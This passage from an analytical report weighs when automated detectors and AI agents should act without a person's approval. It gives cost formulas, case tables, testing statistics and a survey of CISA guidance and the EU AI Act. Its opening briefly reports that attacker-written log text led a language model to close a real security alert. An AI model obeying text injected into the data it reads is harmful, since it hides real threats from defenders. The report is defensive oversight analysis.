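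Attackers can also try to prevent an alarm. In the simulated company, text that an attacker wrote into the logs sometimes led the language model to close a real alert. The fixed policy reduced this risk because it did not let the model decide how to handle the riskiest alerts.

Limiting the response works whatever the attacker does, whereas a better detector helps only partly because the attacker can adapt to it. If the defender in the cyber range could isolate at most two office computers at a time, it could lose no more than 1,200 points to provoked alarms in two hours. The cap would also protect against an ordinary software fault that made every machine look infected at once. It would leave some machines exposed if a real intruder attacked many at once, so the program should call an operator as soon as it reaches the cap.

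## What error rates justify acting without a person

A program that needs a person's approval before acting makes fewer needless interventions, but a real threat goes on doing damage until the person answers. The simple break-even rule only compares acting on an alarm with ignoring it, so a designer also has to compare acting at once with waiting for approval.

### Acting at once or asking first

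As before, P is the share of alarms that are true and C is the harm from a needless action. L is the loss if nobody stops a real threat, and W is the harm the threat does while a person decides. The person approves a share h of the justified actions and a share f of the needless ones.

A machine that acts at once on every alarm does harm only when the alarm is false, so its average cost per alarm is (1 − P) × C. If a person has to approve each action, a real threat costs L when the person refuses and W when the person agrees. A false alarm costs C when the person approves it by mistake. The average cost is then

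P × [(1 − h)L + hW] + (1 − P) × f × C.

Acting at once is cheaper when

P × [(1 − h)L + hW] > (1 − P)(1 − f)C.

The rule compares the harm from the person's delays and wrong refusals with the harm the person prevents by refusing needless actions. It leaves out the cost of the person's time.

Suppose one alarm in ten is true, an unstopped threat does 100 units of harm and a needless action does 5. The person approves 90% of justified actions and 10% of needless ones. If the threat does 1 unit of harm during the wait, requiring approval adds an expected 0.1 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.09 units of harm per alarm through missed threats and delay. It prevents 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05 units of harm from needless actions, so the person should decide. If the threat does 60 units of harm during the wait, the added harm rises to 6.4 and the machine should act. The answer changes when the harm during the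 wait reaches about 34 units, a third of the harm from an unstopped threat.

With the same figures, the break-even precision for acting alone rather than waiting for a person's approval is 29% with the short wait and 6.6% with the long one. Acting is better than ignoring the alarm when precision is above 4.8%. In a short circuit, nearly all the damage happens during the wait, so W is close to L and approval prevents almost nothing. The break-even precision is then nearly the same whether the alternative is a person's approval or doing nothing. With a perfect reviewer (h = 1 and f = 0), only the harm done during the wait can justify acting alone.

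The unaided analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial accepted 82% of real threats and 35% of false alarms as real. With those rates and the short wait, the break-even precision falls from 29% to 15%. A reviewer who approved a random tenth of all actions, because a tenth of the alarms are true, would do worse still. Review would then add an expected loss of 9.01 units per alarm from missed and delayed responses and avoid 4.05 units from false alarms, so the machine should act alone even though the wait itself does almost no harm. But a poor reviewer doesn't make the machine more accurate. Acting alone causes an expected loss of 4.5 units per alarm in this example, and a reviewer with enough time and evidence to approve 90% of real threats and only 10% of false alarms would reduce that to 1.54.

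*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a similar expected-value criterion for whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The criterion uses the miss and false alarm rates of both, the harm or benefit of each outcome, and the prior probability of a failure. The rule above instead has the person judge the machine's alarms, and it also counts the harm done during the wait.

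The cost of the person's time belongs on the left side. In the short-wait example, a review would change the answer only if it cost at least about 3 units, more than half the cost of a needless action. Morin and Moore put the cost of a review at $9.89, so it matters mainly when a needless action costs about as little, as when software logs an employee out for a minute.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the cost of review in more detail. In its model, an AI agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, and errors build on earlier unreviewed errors, so the harm per unreviewed action grows with *a*. If that harm exceeds the cost of a review even without this growth, people should review everything. If it starts at a third of the cost of a review, the best share in the worked example is 0.78, so people review about a fifth of the actions. The model leaves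 out harm that occurs while waiting for a review, so under it a short circuit would go to a reviewer because the stakes are high.

### Eleven cases side by side

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) names five properties that limit how far a designer may automate an action: how severe a mistake would be, how quickly someone could undo it, whether there is time for a person to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. It ranks reversibility first, because a mistake that someone can undo causes only a limited loss. If there is too little time for a review, the designer must either let the machine act without approval or leave the action out.

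The table applies most of these tests to the cases covered so far, and also shows precision and whether errors occur together. "Unknown" means the operators and researchers named for that case gave no figure.

| Case | Time available | Precision or nearest measure | A needless action | Do errors come together? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | About 0.1 second | 94% of operations correct in 2024 | One line out, usually briefly; rarely a cascade | Yes, on a stressed grid | Relay |
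| Solar inverters, 2016 | Seconds | Unknown | Output lost for minutes, then returns by itself | Yes, through shared settings | Inverter |
| Data centers, 2024 | About 20 milliseconds without batteries | Unknown | Load off the grid for hours, until staff reconnect it | Yes, at about 60 connection points | Backup-power controls |
| Fast-trip power lines | About 0.1 second | Unknown for fires prevented | Hours without power, until a crew checks the line | Unknown | Breaker or recloser |
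| Trains and earthquake alerts | Up to about a minute | 99% if any earthquake counts, near zero if only damaging ones do | A few minutes' delay | Yes, one false alert can reach many lines | Software |
| Reactor scrams | Seconds | Unknown; about 0.4 scrams per 7,000 critical hours, true and false | Days offline, and a restart with its own hazards | Yes, among channels in one plant | Protection system or operators |
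| Refinery alarms, 1994 | Minutes | Unknown; probably mostly true | Unknown | Yes, one fault can set off hundreds | Operators |
| Alerts at one security center | Minutes to hours | 0.01% | A few minutes of an analyst's time | Yes, when one rule misfires | Analysts |
| Antivirus update, 2010 | Unknown | Unknown | Computer disabled until a technician repairs it | Yes, thousands at once | Software |
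| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Five and a half days without the main line | One decision stopped everything | Supervisor |
| Cyber-range defenders | About two hours | Unknown; each attack step falsely appeared in 3.3% of time steps | A computer isolated or switched off | Unknown | Programs or people, depending on the test |

Action is automatic in every row where the time available is known to be a minute or less, and people decide in most of the other rows. The exception is antivirus software, which acts automatically even where a person might have had time to decide.

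Only three of the eleven rows give a figure that approximates precision, and those figures do not track how much trouble each case caused. Hardly any earthquake alerts precede damage, but a needless alert delays train passengers by only a few minutes. Relays are right about 94% of the time, but needless trips still helped cause the 2003 blackout, which affected 50 million people. The largest failures in the table came from many devices making the same mistake at once. This also happened at the data centers, where the equipment worked as its owners had configured it.

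The cases differ in how the system recovers. Trains speed up again and solar inverters restart without help, whereas the data centers of 2024, the fast-trip lines and the computers that lost a Windows file needed people to restore normal operation. The cases also differ in whether the owner or the neighbors bear the consequences of a needless action.

### How many clean trials it takes

A designer who has worked out the highest false positive rate acceptable for an action must still show that the detector stays below it. If the true rate is q, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3, so a run with no false alarms rules out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a false alarm, or about 474,000 in total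 if one occurs.

A detector needs an error rate well below the claimed one to be likely to pass the test. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without an error. A detector with a tenth of that rate still fails about a quarter of the time, and a 95% chance of passing requires about one-sixtieth of the claimed rate.

The industrial-network detector that Alemayehu and colleagues built makes 340 decisions a second, so it could make 300,000 in under 15 minutes, but they would all concern the same quarter-hour of one site's traffic. A maintenance program that resembles an attack would cause thousands of errors if it ran during that time and none if it didn't. Suppose the decisions come in batches of 1,000 that share the same traffic, and errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.01. The usual correction divides the number of decisions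 by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The 300,000 decisions then count as about 27,000 independent ones, and a run with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 9,000.

Pooling data from many sites helps if they use the same equipment. Showing that a reactor protection system trips falsely less than once in 100 years would take 300 reactor-years without a false trip, which the 94 US reactors accumulate in a little over three years. But their equipment differs, and a fleet-wide average could hide one bad design.

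A clean record also stops applying when the detector or its operating conditions change. McAfee's software had presumably scanned svchost.exe millions of times without removing it before April 2010, but those scans were no evidence about the update that did remove it. Solar inverters can run for months without a false trip until a fault produces a phase jump of a size that triggers one. A vendor that updates its detection patterns daily never accumulates a long record for any one version, so staged releases have to catch some of the errors that testing cannot.

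The detection rate needs evidence too. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 90% of attacks takes at least 29 attacks, all of them caught. Waterfall Security counted 76 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2024, so no plant will see 29. Testers can stage enough attacks, but only of the kinds they think of.

An automatic action needs less proof if it does less harm when triggered needlessly. Suppose there is one threat for every 100,000 harmless cases, the detector catches 90% of threats, and a needless action does as much harm as a justified one prevents. The simple rule then allows 0.9 false alarms per 100,000 harmless cases, and showing that a detector meets this limit takes about 333,000 harmless trials without a false alarm. If a milder action does a hundredth of the harm when needless and prevents half as much when justified, the rule allows 45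 false alarms per 100,000, and about 6,700 such trials are enough.

### Smaller steps and second signals

Designers can often avoid choosing between full automatic action and waiting for approval. The table continues the example above, in which one alarm in ten is true, and gives the average cost per alarm. The holding step costs 0.5 units every time and prevents 90% of the harm done during the wait. The second signal arrives immediately, in 80% of real threats and 5% of false alarms.

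| Response | Wait costs 1 unit | Wait costs 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Act at once on every alarm | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ask a person first | 1.54 | 6.85 |
| Take a holding step, then ask | 1.96 | 2.49 |
| Act at once if a second signal agrees, otherwise ask | 0.87 | 1.93 |

When waiting would cause heavy losses, using a holding step leads to little more than half the loss of acting at once, but the step adds needless loss when waiting does little harm. BART slows its trains instead of stopping them, and Ghanem's design for factories responds to weak signs of intrusion with extra logging or an additional login check. Such a step is useful as a hold only if it slows the threat. Extra logging does not slow an intruder, but it gives the reviewer better evidence, which raises h and lowers f.

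An action can also expire automatically. If software isolates a computer for ten minutes and then reconnects it unless a person extends the isolation, a false alarm disconnects the computer for only ten minutes, even when nobody is on duty. But an intruder who knows the timing can wait for the reconnection, so the system should at least isolate the computer again if the alarm recurs.

Many systems disconnect automatically but rely on people to reconnect. This makes sense for power lines in dry grass, but the harm from a false alarm then depends on how fast people can work, and the delays are longest when many false alarms happen at once. The McAfee update disabled about 8,000 computers at the University of Michigan. If each took a technician 15 minutes to repair, the repairs would take 2,000 hours of work, or 20 hours for a team of 100. A designer who estimated the harm of a needless quarantine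 by considering a single computer would count only the 15 minutes of repair and miss the hours spent waiting for a technician.

Waiting for a second signal did best in both columns of the table. An alarm with the second signal is true 64% of the time, well above the break-even precision for acting without a person. An alarm without it is true only about 2% of the time, so a person should look first. These gains depend on the two signals making errors independently. If the second signal repeated the first detector's mistakes and appeared in 80% of false alarms too, the cost in the short-wait column would be 3.91, about two and a half times the cost of asking a person about every alarm.

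The three voltage dips that disconnected Virginia's data centers in 2024 all came from one damaged arrester, but the equipment counted them as separate evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* uses the term "m-strike policy" for a rule that acts after a fixed number of signals. It instead calculates how long a company should wait before acting on a signal about a user, given how few users are hackers. Because the optimal waiting time is hard to put into practice, the study also derives a simpler rule. In its simulations, that rule did better than both m-strike policies and a policy based on Bayes' rule alone.

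*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested a way of combining signals that lose weight as they age. Each signal about a person, device or program raises its risk score r by the formula r → 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w is the weight of the signal, and the score halves every six hours. An alert is triggered at 0.7, which usually takes two signals. For example, signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.45 that arrive about an hour apart give a score of about 0.7. If the second came six hours after the first, the score would be only about 0.59, so an intruder who works slowly can avoid triggering an alert. The study also let risk spread between linked accounts and machines, so that a strange login on a laptop counted toward suspicion of a server it had contacted. With the same signals and a limit of ten false alarms a day, this raised the share of attacks detected among those that crossed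 several systems from 62% to 81%. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of all attacks found within that limit fell by half.

Another approach is to give the machine more freedom as its confidence rises. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes AI agents that repair charging stations:

| Agent's confidence that the action will work | What happens |
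|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Acts and records it |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | Acts and notifies an operator |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | Recommends the action and waits up to four hours for approval |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Passes the case to a person with full context |
| Below 0.50 | Leaves it to an expert |

The design uses past cases to set the cutoff for acting without a person, by limiting the share of actions above the cutoff that failed. The paper calls this share a false-positive rate, but it is closer to one minus precision. Showing that the share is below 10% takes 30 past actions without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 300.

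A single cutoff for every action is hard to defend. If a reviewer approves 90% of justified actions and 10% of needless ones, and waiting for the review does no harm, then at 90% precision acting alone is better exactly when L, the loss a justified action prevents, is greater than C, the harm a needless action does. Restarting a frozen charger's software probably meets that condition. The design bans the agent from some other actions at any confidence, including those that affect emergency stops, high-voltage contactors, safety firmware and grid protection relays, which still trip by themselves.

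### What the agencies and the EU require

The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 is voluntary and mainly concerns machine learning and language models. The agencies say operators may also apply it to systems that follow fixed logic, such as ordinary relays and shutdown systems.

The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. For other AI, they advise operators to limit how much it actively controls without a human in the loop. Where a system changes control logic, they recommend adding points at which a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds or readings from separate sensors. They also recommend testing the AI on dedicated equipment before using it in a live plant, and warn that staff who rely on it may lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

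Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, for instance when the AI's performance falls below a given level. False alarms are easier to track than missed attacks, because a plant can count false alarms as they happen but may never learn of an attack that the AI missed. A detector that has stopped working also raises no false alarms, so operators would need to stage attacks from time to time to check that it still detects them.

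The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duty of human oversight does not yet apply to infrastructure. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy, but the article gives no error rate.

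Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action. Its one strict approval rule requires two people to confirm a result, but it covers only remote biometric identification. An AI system that opens a breaker in a tenth of a second could apparently comply if staff can switch it off, even though they could stop only its next action. The term "a safe state" is also ambiguous on a power grid, because taking a solar plant offline protects the plant but may endanger everyone else on the grid.

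EU law classes AI systems in infrastructure as high-risk if they are safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. A model already on sale before the relevant date can generally stay on the market without meeting the new obligations unless its design changes significantly. Utilities keep equipment for decades, so some systems may stay exempt from the oversight rules for a long time.

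The amendment also narrowed "safety component" to mean a component that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category on 19 May 2026, according to Ahmadi and Haas (2026) of the law firm Taylor Wessing. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the draft treats controlling or supervising another safety system as a safety function. Software that adjusted the settings of protective relays would therefore probably be high-risk.

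The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are less clear about systems that only warn. An AI system that monitors water pressure is high-risk. A tool that predicts power outages and alerts the control room is not, because it takes no action and a false warning causes no outage. That reasoning doesn't cover missed outages. Grid operators could come to treat the tool's silence as a sign that no outage is coming, as the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial relied on the AI agent's harmless verdicts. Two of the examples are also hard to tell apart. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check.

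Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. The Commission's example of exempt security software watches network traffic, alerts staff, and is independent of the systems that control the grid. The program that Le and Stadler trained would not fit this example because it reboots water tank controllers. Its purpose is security, but a mistaken reset could endanger the water supply, which might make it a safety component under the second half of the new definition. It is unclear from the text which provision prevails.

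Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the EU's AI Act, but most of those standards do not exist yet. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.
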